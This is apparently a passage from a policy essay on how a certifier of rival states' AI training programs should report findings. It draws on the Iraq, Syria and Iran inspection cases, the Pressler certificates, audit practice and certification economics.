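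Stating whether a fail is minor or grave would prevent attacks over minor breaches, if the rival believed the label. But the inspected state would argue hard for "minor", and it might treat minor breaches as permitted and go slightly over the limit every quarter. The parties could agree that three minor breaches count as a grave one, but the third would then be far more dangerous than the first two. The certifier must also know how large the breach was, which is difficult when the evidence is incomplete. At Harrow, it could at least calculate how much training the fourth center could have done at full power in nine days. That figure would be an upper limit on the size of any hidden run, but disclosing it would also reveal to the rival how large the center is.

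## What governments did when findings were unclear

No government has yet received a certifier's report on a rival's AI program, but several have received unclear findings about a suspected weapons program and had to choose between attacking and waiting. Letters, memos and memoirs show what leaders did with the findings in five such cases, involving Iraq, Syria and Iran. International inspectors wrote the findings in three. In the other two, which concern Syria and Iran in 2007, American intelligence agencies reported to their own president. He could question the analysts and had little reason to fear that they secretly served the other side, so these two cases are less comparable to a neutral certifier's report.

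### Iraq, December 1998

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. Iraq broke off cooperation with UNSCOM in the autumn of 1998. On November 14, with American aircraft already in the air, it promised to cooperate fully, and President Clinton called off the attack. UNSCOM then spent about a month testing the promise. A finding of full cooperation would have opened a Security Council review of Iraq's disarmament, which Iraq hoped would lead to an end to economic sanctions.

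UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan on December 15. In *The Iraq Crisis*, Butler (1998) concluded that Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised" and that UNSCOM was unable to do its disarmament work "and, thus, to give the Council the assurances it requires". In effect, he gave Iraq a failing verdict on cooperation and an inconclusive one on weapons. He mentioned "solid evidence" of forbidden material at a site that his inspectors could not properly search, but he did not conclude that Iraq still had forbidden weapons.

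The IAEA had written a much milder letter the day before. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of its policy toward Iraq, the agency reported that Iraq had "provided the necessary level of co-operation" for it to finish its tasks "efficiently and effectively". The IAEA had only a few questions left about the nuclear program, while UNSCOM was asking for documents and surprise visits that Iraq badly wanted to avoid. Annan sent both letters to the Security Council, described UNSCOM's letter as "a mixed picture", and suggested three options: hold no review for now, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review.

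The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq the next day, while the Council was still discussing the letters. They attacked nearly 100 sites in four days. Clinton (1998), in *Address to the Nation Announcing Military Strikes on Iraq*, quoted Butler's conclusion but left out the clause about assurances. He told viewers that the inspectors were saying their work would be "a sham", a word Butler had not used. He listed Iraq's nuclear program among the targets and did not mention the IAEA's letter.

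Clinton's national security advisor, Sandy Berger, told reporters that UNSCOM's conclusion was "unambiguous", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). Two weeks earlier, he had warned Clinton that Iraq would most likely block just one or two inspections, according to declassified memos in the Clinton Library's *"Operation Desert Fox" (Battle Damage Assessment)* (2026). The basis for military action would then "be uncertain", and a strike would be "a tough sell" abroad. One alternative was to use the blocked inspections to stall the Council's review. Berger wrote on December 3 that Butler "would have to agree to give us a legal pretext" for this. The pretext was for delaying the review, not for bombing, although Berger thought that blocking the review would probably lead Iraq to expel the inspectors and then to the use of force.

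A calendar attached to the memo, also dated December 3, lists a presidential "decision to strike" on the day after the inspections were due to end. This was presumably a contingency plan, since the memo leaves the decision open, but preparations were certainly under way before the letter arrived. *With Advance Word on U.N. Report, Clinton Set Strikes in Motion* (Broder and Crossette, 1998) reported that Clinton ordered a 72-hour countdown on December 13, after Butler told him what the letter would contain. Officials said the letter held little that Washington hadn't known for days or weeks. Butler insisted that he had written it from the facts and that it "danced to no one's tune".

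The letter therefore gave Washington little new information, but it still mattered. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the United States had been ready to act at any time in December but would not do so until Butler had reported. If Butler had written as mildly as the IAEA, the Council's review would probably have gone ahead. Berger expected that a new crisis would then follow early in the new year, so a milder letter might only have delayed an attack.

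Two earlier letters show that the outcome did not depend on wording alone. In August, Butler (1998) told the Council that UNSCOM could no longer provide "the same level of assurances" about Iraq. On November 2, he wrote that it could not provide "any level of assurance", according to the Iraq Inquiry. No attack followed the August letter, and Clinton called off the November strike when Iraq backed down. When he called it off, however, he publicly set five tests of cooperation and warned that he would act if Iraq failed them. In December, similar words from Butler led to bombing because Clinton had tied his reputation to the result. He argued in his address that doing nothing would destroy the credibility of American power. Agreeing beforehand to attack in response to a certifier's verdict could have the same effect.

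Butler's letter did not settle the argument in the Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted; United States, United Kingdom Say Diplomacy Exhausted* (1998), Iraq's ambassador complained that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections. Butler had written that Iraq cooperated with most of the routine monitoring inspections, but he had also described six visits to search for hidden weapons work. Inspectors never got satisfactory access to one site, and the Iraqis had cleared out or prepared the buildings at two others beforehand. Iraq could therefore cite a failure rate below 2%, while its critics could point to problems at half of the sites that mattered most. Russia accused Butler of giving a distorted picture, and China called his role dishonorable.

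At Harrow, the percentage of logs that were complete could mislead in the same way. The certifier might have 98% of the records it asked for, but the missing 2% could cover the only nine days that mattered.

The bombing also made later findings harder to obtain. Britain's defense ministry estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile program by one to two years and disrupted other weapons work for several months. But the inspectors, who had left Iraq just before the attack, did not return for nearly four years. Annan recalled in his memoir, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that he had repeatedly asked what would happen after any bombing and never got an answer. Berger conceded on the first night that air strikes were "obviously not as good as UNSCOM".

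### Iraq, January to March 2003

In November 2002, the Security Council gave Iraq what it called a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned there that month while the United States was threatening to invade. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, reported to the Council on January 27, 2003. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) refused to guess whether Iraq still had forbidden weapons. Iraqi officials wanted the benefit of the doubt, but he answered that "presumptions do not solve the problem".

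He then described what was missing in great detail:

| Subject | Iraq's account | What Blix reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical bombs used in 1983–1988 | 19,500 | An Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for |
| Anthrax | About 8,500 liters, all destroyed in 1991 | There was no convincing evidence of the destruction, and some "might still exist" |
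| VX, a nerve agent | A few tonnes of poor quality, never put into weapons | There were signs of higher quality and of use in weapons |
| Al Samoud 2 missile | The final version would stay within the 150 km limit | Iraq had tested it to 183 km |

Most of these entries describe gaps in the evidence. A government that had destroyed its anthrax and kept no records would look much the same on this list as one that had hidden it. The missile is different because inspectors could compare a known range with a known limit, though Blix still wanted more technical work before reaching a conclusion.

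Blix also judged that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well so far" in letting inspectors into buildings, but that it did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On February 5, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case for action to the Council, arguing that Iraq had the weapons. Blix's report had left that question open, but it supplied some of Powell's best material, including the judgment about disarmament, which he quoted, and the unanswered questions about anthrax.

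Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on January 27, 2003, that his inspectors had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear program (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). With continued cooperation, he expected to provide "credible assurance that Iraq has no nuclear weapons programme" within the next few months. A certifier waiting for Harrow's missing logs would be asking for time in the same way.

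By March 7, ElBaradei's inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme", according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. ElBaradei also addressed two of the main claims about that program. One was that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. After studying designs, purchase records and committee minutes, IAEA experts concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The other claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The inspectors compared the documents behind it with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were not authentic.

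Blix reported the same day that Iraq had become more cooperative since the end of January. He advised the Council to judge the new measures by how many "question marks they actually succeed in straightening out", according to PBS (2003). Also on March 7, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution that would give Iraq until March 17 to show full cooperation, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*. On March 16, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The IAEA's finding had not changed when the inspectors left, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The invasion began a few days after they left.

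There is little sign that either man's findings changed Washington's decision. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published documents showing that officials had drafted a public paper on Iraq's weapons by July 2002, before anyone had requested the formal intelligence estimate. This evidence concerns American intelligence, not the UN reports, but a government already preparing its public case in July was unlikely to be open to what inspectors would find the following January.

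The findings had more influence on governments that were still undecided. The United States, Britain and Spain could not win enough support in the Council and withdrew their resolution without a vote. France, Germany and Russia argued that the inspections were making progress and should continue. The reports did not prevent the war, but they made it harder for the United States to claim the Council's support.

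After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They also found no revived nuclear program, which confirmed that ElBaradei had been right. Blix's refusal to guess had been reasonable too, but most of his long list of unanswered questions reflected missing proof rather than hidden weapons. ElBaradei's detailed work on the tubes and the Niger documents showed other governments why two of the main accusations were weak.

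### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that appeared to be a nuclear reactor similar to one in North Korea. President George W. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points* that American analysts had high confidence that the building housed a reactor, but only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program. They had not found the other facilities Syria would need to turn the reactor's plutonium into a weapon.

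Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the building. Bush recalls replying that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Bush offered instead to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. Olmert found this plan disturbing, and Israel destroyed the building on September 6.

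Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows a leader holding back because of a graded finding. Yet "low confidence" meant that the evidence was thin, not that a weapons program was unlikely. Bush seems to have needed evidence he could defend in public, a stricter requirement than believing that a program probably existed. His caution is understandable after Iraq, where American agencies had confidently described weapons that did not exist.

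Bush had reasons to hold back besides the analysts' low confidence. His defense secretary, Robert Gates, opposed a strike, and American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cheney recalls in his memoir that he argued for bombing the reactor and that nobody else in the room agreed. Bush might therefore have declined even if the analysts had been more confident about weapons.

Olmert had seen much of the same evidence and reached the opposite decision. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more directly than the United States, so he was presumably willing to attack on weaker evidence. He also had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. The two governments agreed on what the building was but differed over how much risk they could accept and how long they could wait, so a more precise estimate of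 Syria's intentions might not have led them to the same decision.

The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. By then, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, so inspectors had to rely on traces of uranium, satellite images and information from other governments.

### Iran, 2007

On December 3, 2007, the American intelligence agencies published the main conclusions of an estimate on Iran. They judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the declared enrichment plants. Iran was still expanding those plants, which could later help it make material for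 a bomb.

Many readers took the estimate as good news and overlooked the footnote. Bush had the conclusions published partly because he expected them to leak. He complains in *Decision Points* that the estimate made it harder to win support for sanctions and "tied my hands on the military side". He asks how he could have explained bombing a country's nuclear facilities when his own agencies had said it had no active weapons program.

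Bush's account is good evidence that the estimate restricted his options, but weaker evidence that it prevented a war. He had other reasons for caution, including doubts that bombing would work and fears about the effect on Iraq. He may also have wanted his account to explain to critics why he had left the problem to his successor.

Bush remained worried about Iran even after the estimate, but a published finding by his own agencies would have made an attack very hard to defend to Congress and allied governments. A certifier's public statement might restrain a suspicious leader in the same way. A confidential report would be less effective because critics at home could not cite it against an attack.

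Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had probably stopped the weapons work in 2003, but he thought it had since resumed. Israel nevertheless did not attack Iran at that time. Foreign governments were free to reject the American estimate, and a rival might feel just as free to reject a certifier's verdict.

### Iran, June 2025

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, which journalists soon obtained. The agency had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear program of the kind Iran had run before 2003, but it could not assure them that Iran's program was entirely peaceful. Iran had not explained uranium traces at several undeclared sites, and it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

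On June 12, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board had formally failed Iran, but it had not found that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran early the next morning, and the United States joined on June 22.

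Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN on June 17 that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". The statement was consistent with his report, but it came four days into the war. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said it was too late and accused Grossi of obscuring the truth in a biased report that other governments had used to justify the resolution.

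The Board's vote is unlikely to have caused the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024 and had originally planned it for April 2025. President Trump's 60-day period for negotiations had also just ended. Israel said it also had its own intelligence about recent Iranian work on weapons. The vote may still have affected the exact date, and it gave supporters of the attack a recent international finding to cite.

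In 2025, American intelligence did not restrain Trump as it had restrained Bush in 2007. In March, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded Trump of this in June, he said he did not care what she had said. The restraint Bush described therefore depended on the leader as well as the finding.

As in 1998, inspectors knew less after the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and later let inspectors visit only some of the sites that had not been bombed. In November, the agency reported that it had lost track of the enriched uranium and that checking the stockpile was long overdue. In less than a year, the main question about the uranium had changed from what Iran intended to do with it to where it was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28,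 2026.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Finding | What followed | Apparent effect of the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1998 | Fail on cooperation, inconclusive on weapons | American and British bombing | Served as a trigger and a justification, and probably affected the timing |
| Iraq, 2003 | Inconclusive on chemical and biological weapons, no evidence of a nuclear program | Invasion | Supplied arguments to both sides, but hardly affected Washington's decision |
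| Syria, 2007 | High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program | The United States declined to attack, and Israel bombed | Probably helped restrain Bush, but not Olmert |
| Iran, 2007 | High confidence that weapons work had stopped in 2003 | No attack | Made an attack harder to defend in public |
| Iran, 2025 | Fail on cooperation, no credible indications of a structured weapons program | Israeli and then American bombing | Served as a justification for an older plan |

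In 1998 and 2025, inspectors or their governing board failed a country on cooperation without finding that it had the forbidden weapons. Attackers then cited this failure as support for a claim about weapons. Obstruction is some evidence of weapons, because a government with something to hide has more reason to obstruct inspectors. But Iraq obstructed them for other reasons too, including fear that they were helping the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A certifier could make the two judgments harder to confuse by reporting them separately. For Harrow, it might write that the state had failed to keep complete logs and that the chance of a breach was 10%. A rival could still quote only the failure, but anyone who read the full statement would see the omission.

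The cases do not show that one form of report is safer than another. The United States showed restraint in 2007 after receiving graded findings, while the attacks on Iraq followed long narrative reports. But the graded findings came from President Bush's own agencies, soon after a war that had made him distrust weak evidence. He had also received findings in 2003, and his experience between then and 2007 may explain the change better than the form of the findings does.

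Detailed findings seem to have helped people who were still undecided. Leaders who wanted to attack cited the most alarming passages and ignored the rest, as Clinton did with the two letters of December 1998. Governments that opposed an attack cited the reassuring passages instead. In 2003, ElBaradei's explanation of the aluminum tubes gave undecided governments something they could check, while Cheney rejected his conclusion. Separate confidence levels for Syria's reactor and its weapons program gave Bush a reason to wait, which a single verdict of "suspicious" would not have done.

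Five cases can't show how often an unclear finding leads to an attack. They are well known largely because a war followed or seemed possible, and leaders' memoirs rarely discuss attacks they never considered. For dozens of countries each year, the IAEA can't conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, often because it lacks the necessary access or hasn't finished its evaluation. Iran is one of them, but most of the others have never faced an attack over their nuclear programs. Butler's letter of August 1998, which few people remember, was also an unclear finding that led to no attack.

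The targets were unusual as well. Iraq, Syria and Iran all had hostile relations with the countries that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If Harrow belonged to the United States or China, an open attack would risk a much more dangerous response. Covert sabotage would carry less risk, but these cases are a poor guide to it because a government that sabotaged a program after an unclear finding might never admit it.

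## Whether a certifier can keep its verdicts honest

In 1998 and 2025, governments that wanted to bomb a country quoted inspectors' findings against it. This history gives a certifier a reason not to supply another such finding. Staff who are sure Harrow broke the limit may still pass it, without any bribe or threat, if they think a war would do more harm than the breach. This policy would be secret, unlike the announced rule that passes some violators.

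A rival would eventually notice if a certifier passed every program. The honest certifier in the earlier example, which wrongly failed 5% of compliant programs, failed one program in eight overall. If a rival starts with a 30% suspicion that the certifier passes everybody, and then sees it pass 20 programs in a row, that suspicion rises to 86%. Another pass would then lower the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 10% to 9%. Even if the rival knew that all 20 programs had complied, its suspicion would rise to 54%, because an honest certifier would probably have raised a false alarm by then.

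### The Pressler certificates

From 1985, the Pressler Amendment, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2375*, barred military aid to Pakistan unless the American president certified each year that Pakistan did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The United States was arming the Afghans who were fighting the Soviet army and needed Pakistan's help, but Pakistan was secretly working on a nuclear bomb. Former officials have described how presidents kept issuing the certificate.

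Reagan's *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986) certifies both in a single sentence. His memoranda of December 1987 and November 1988 repeat it word for word, although the evidence had changed a good deal. In autumn 1986, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence reports of dramatic recent progress. According to Hersh's *On the Nuclear Edge* (1993), American agencies widely agreed by 1987 that Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for perhaps six devices. The CIA had also found that Pakistan could make the uranium metal a warhead needs.

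Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Hersh that there was "an intelligence basis for not certifying from 1987 on". The administration reasoned that nobody had specific evidence that Pakistan had done what it was known to be able to do.

The word "possess" left room for this argument. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article by a nuclear historian in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes a report by State Department legal advisers that was not the department's official view. The advisers thought a country possessed a device even if it kept the parts in different places, but not if it lacked one essential part, whether for technical reasons or by choice. On that reading, Pakistan could have everything except one essential part and still pass. A stricter draft, which a Senate committee replaced by 9 votes to 8, would also have required the president to certify that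 Pakistan was not developing or acquiring a device. Senator Larry Pressler, who sponsored the replacement, says in a book from Penguin India that the stricter version would probably have ended the aid sooner.

Officials also had a reason not to learn too much. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, they feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its program, they would be unable to certify it. A certifier under similar pressure might not search hard for Harrow's missing logs.

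The verdict was partly negotiated. In June 1989, Hersh reports, President George H. W. Bush told Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, that he would certify her country that year, but would do so in 1990 only if she could assure him that it would not make bomb cores. In October 1990 he told Congress that he could no longer certify, and the United States withheld 28 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered (Pressler, 1995). By then there was new evidence, including intelligence that Pakistan had begun assembling weapons, but Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan, so Washington had much less to lose by answering honestly. American agencies already believed that Pakistan had at least six weapons.

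The presidents who made these certifications were not neutral, since each was reporting on an ally to his own legislature and wanted the aid to continue. They also had less reason than a certifier of AI programs to fear that a refusal would start a war. Officials worried about an Indian preemptive strike on Pakistan, as Burr (2015) documents in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, but Afghanistan seems to have mattered far more. The case is therefore better evidence of how officials stretch a standard than of how often a neutral body would do so.

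A second law, the Solarz Amendment, cut off aid to countries that illegally tried to buy American goods for a nuclear weapon, but it let the president waive the penalty. On December 17, 1987, the day Reagan signed that year's certificate, a jury convicted Arshad Pervez over an attempt to buy special steel and beryllium for Pakistan's nuclear program. A month later, Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment and waived the penalty, citing U.S. strategic interests (Reagan Library 1988). The waiver let him acknowledge the violation without stopping the aid. It was probably not the only reason he acknowledged it, since the conviction had made the violation very hard to deny.

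### The certificates on the Iran deal

In the Iran case, the president refused a certificate that the inspectors' findings supported. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA checked that Iran kept to the limits. A separate American law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether he could certify four things. The first three were that Iran was fully carrying out the deal, had not committed a material breach, and had not done anything that could significantly advance a weapons program. The fourth was that suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security.

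President Trump certified all four in April and July 2017 and refused on October 13. The IAEA's director said the same day that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson accepted that Iran was in technical compliance. Trump accused Iran of violations, including twice exceeding a limit on heavy water, but his formal ground for refusing was that the sanctions relief was not proportionate. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure, which it did not use. Trump left the deal in May 2018.

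Trump was no more neutral than Reagan, since he had campaigned against the deal. Both laws combined a factual question with a policy question. Reagan had to judge whether aid would make a Pakistani bomb less likely, and he told Congress that it was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan. Trump had to judge whether the deal was worth what the United States gave up for it. A certifier of AI programs should answer only the factual question. If it also had to judge whether a pass would promote peace, it could pass a program in breach without saying anything false.

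The public could see what had happened in the Iranian case because the IAEA reported separately and journalists obtained its reports. In Pakistan's case, the evidence behind the certificates was secret.

### Audits that nearly always pass

Certifiers may rarely issue a fail if its consequences are too severe, as in American company audits. Auditing standards allow an auditor to issue a qualified or adverse opinion on misstated accounts. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, accepts only clean opinions, with rare exceptions. Bowlin and colleagues, who compared this "must-pass" rule with alternatives in an experiment, cite a count of only eight public companies that received qualified opinions between 2000 and 2015.

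An auditor who finds a serious error can persuade the company to correct it, refuse to sign and force the company off the stock exchange, or let the error stand. Delisting would hurt the auditor as well as the company, so managers may doubt that the auditor would refuse to sign. Research cited by Bowlin and colleagues suggests that auditors do sometimes let known errors stand.

Companies correct errors before they publish their accounts, so the low number of qualified opinions doesn't prove that auditors usually give in. A certifier could work in the same way, privately telling Harrow's managers to stop a forbidden run and then issuing an accurate pass. This would end some breaches without alarming anybody. But a finished training run can't be undone the way an accounting error can be corrected, and the model it produced is easy to copy. The rival would also never learn how often the certifier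 had intervened.

### What certifiers and sellers gain from simple verdicts

A certifier may also have commercial reasons to reveal little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that test sellers who already know their own quality. It finds that in a range of markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, while competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

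A monopoly certifier can profit from a certificate that reveals nothing. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and the monopoly certifies everyone who pays. If every seller buys a certificate, buyers value a certified product at 50, the average, and can assume that a product without one is worth 0. The monopoly can therefore charge almost 50. If it published exact scores instead, weak sellers would stay away, and buyers would value uncertified products at that group's average. The monopoly's most profitable fee would be 25, only the top half of sellers would pay, and its income would fall by three quarters.

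Governments would probably fund a certifier of AI programs directly, so it would have no fee to maximize. But it would need states to keep admitting its inspectors, which could tempt it to set an easy standard. Coarse grades can be a legitimate way to persuade states to participate, but an easy standard may make the certificate too uninformative to justify taking part. An uninformative certificate is also less useful to a state than to a seller. A rival that put the chance of a breach at 30% before certification would still put it at 30% afterwards, and would attack if its threshold for attacking was 25%, so the certificate would satisfy only rivals that were going to wait anyway.

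In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model a seller who starts out knowing no more than the buyers and privately chooses a test. The test may produce no usable result, so the seller can hide a bad result by claiming this happened. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result.

Sellers then choose the test that would make buyers value an undisclosed result least. If they used any other test, one of them could secretly switch to this one, disclose the good results, and hide the bad ones, while buyers still paid the higher price for an undisclosed result. That price depends only on the results sellers hide, so they gain nothing by dividing the good results into grades. Pass/fail tests are likely to replace graded ones if they are cheaper or more reliable.

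The tests will also be too easy. Take quality between 0 and 100 again, and suppose that half of all tests produce no result. With a cutoff of *x*, the value of a seller who discloses nothing is

[50 + (x/100)(x/2)] / (1 + x/100)

This is lowest when *x* is about 41, so sellers choose that cutoff. In this example, a cutoff of about 62 would make buyers' estimates as accurate as a pass/fail test can make them. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by imposing a higher minimum standard.

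| | Lizzeri | DeMarzo and colleagues | A certifier of AI programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the inspected party knows beforehand | Its own quality | No more than the buyers | Usually whether it complies, but perhaps not about every run in the country |
| Who chooses the test | The certifier | The seller | The parties, if they agree on it in advance |
| Can the inspected party hide a bad result? | No, once it has paid for the test | Yes | Only if it controls what recipients receive |
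| What a poor result costs | A lower price | A lower price | Possibly an attack |

A certifier under a treaty therefore resembles neither model closely. A state that hired its own inspectors and published only good results would be much more like the seller in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, and other governments would have little reason to believe it. DeMarzo and colleagues' result is also a reason to be cautious about Lizzeri's finding on competition. If certifiers competed for Harrow's approval, and Harrow could hide bad results, it could choose the certifier with the easiest test.

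### Which form is hardest to bend

A pass/fail verdict puts all the pressure on one decision. It also hides gradual deterioration. Reagan certified Pakistan three times in identical words, so readers couldn't tell that the evidence against it had grown. If a machine produces the verdict, nobody can soften it to avoid a war, but officials can still blame a fail on a faulty detector.

A percentage lets the certifier admit bad news gradually. It could have moved from 20% to 40% to 70% on Pakistan without having to choose between reassurance and alarm. But if the certifier knows that a rival will attack above 25%, and its real estimate is 27%, it may find that figure as hard to publish as a fail. It could publish 24% instead, and nobody could prove that figure wrong. A certifier is therefore more likely to give honest percentages if it doesn't know the recipients' attack thresholds.

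A confidential report is the hardest of the three to falsify, because recipients can compare its conclusion with the evidence. To clear a guilty program, the certifier would have to forge records or omit them, though omitting them can be easy. American law required officials to keep certain members of Congress informed about the spread of nuclear weapons. Yet Senator John Glenn and former Representative Stephen Solarz told the journalist Seymour Hersh that they had received no formal briefing on any significant Pakistani purchase, except one that was already public. If a certifier gave recipients a hash of each record on the day its inspectors collected it, recipients could later check whether any of those records were missing from the report.

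### Remedies

Separating the people who find facts from those who give the verdict does not by itself keep the verdict honest. The United States separated them in Pakistan's case. Kerr said the CIA's role was to supply the best available information, which political leaders then used as they chose. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer who worked on Pakistan's program, said most of his colleagues were uncomfortable with the certificates, according to Lokmat Times. The separation may have protected the analysis, but the public saw only the verdict. A certifier's inspectors should therefore be able to send their findings to recipients without the leadership's approval. They could send a one-page statement of what they checked and what they could not explain, which would reveal much less than a full report.

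Separating the verdict from its consequences would also help. Reagan's waiver suggests that an official can report a violation more easily if the penalty isn't automatic. Agreed responses such as a pause or a meeting of leaders would give the certifier less to fear from an honest verdict, though a rival might not keep to them.

The parties can make the standard harder to reinterpret by publishing it before the first inspection. It should define its main terms and state what happens when evidence is missing. The Pressler Amendment did neither, and officials treated a lack of proof that Pakistan had assembled a bomb as grounds for certifying that it had none. For Harrow, the standard might rule out a pass if more than three days of logs are missing. This would reduce the certifier's discretion but produce more inconclusive verdicts, some caused by harmless storage failures.

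Dissenting opinions would show recipients that the staff disagreed. In November 1987, Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, advised Reagan to delay certification to keep up the pressure on Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). A public dissent would have given Congress a reason to ask questions. But a government that wants to attack could quote one dissenter and ignore everyone else, and an inspector from a rival state might dissent out of loyalty. Requiring dissenters to cite their evidence would make unsupported objections easier to spot. Dissenters would also need secure jobs. Barlow says the Pentagon forced him out in 1989 for objecting to a misleading briefing to Congress, and the State Department's inspector general called his departure an injustice.

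Outsiders could check old verdicts if the certifier later released its evidence. Adelman's advice became public 26 years after he gave it, too late to influence anyone involved. A certifier could promise to release its evidence after five years, so that its staff would expect to answer for a false pass during their careers. Chip counts would probably be out of date by then, but locations and some training methods might still be sensitive, and a state might hand over less if it knew everything would become public. The release could discourage dishonesty, but five years is a long time in AI, and it would come too late to correct a dangerous verdict.

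Passes from two independent certifiers can be much more convincing than a pass from one. In the earlier example, a rival that suspected a 30% chance of capture lowered its estimate of a breach from 10% to 4.8% after one pass. If it thinks that each of two certifiers has a separate 30% chance of being captured, passes from both lower the estimate to 2.3%, as much as a pass from a single certifier it trusts completely. However, adding the second certifier doubles a compliant program's chance of at least one fail, from 3.5% to about 7%. If the same pressure would capture both certifiers or neither, two passes lower the estimate only to 3.8%. Fear of starting a war is such a pressure, because both certifiers would feel it.

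Harrow's government should not choose both certifiers. It could appoint one and its rival the other, with both using the same published standard. A pass from the rival's appointee would then be especially convincing, as would a fail from Harrow's. If each certifier sided with the government that appointed it, the rival would learn almost nothing, and it could quote its own appointee's fail to justify an attack, much as Clinton quoted Butler's letter and left out the IAEA's.
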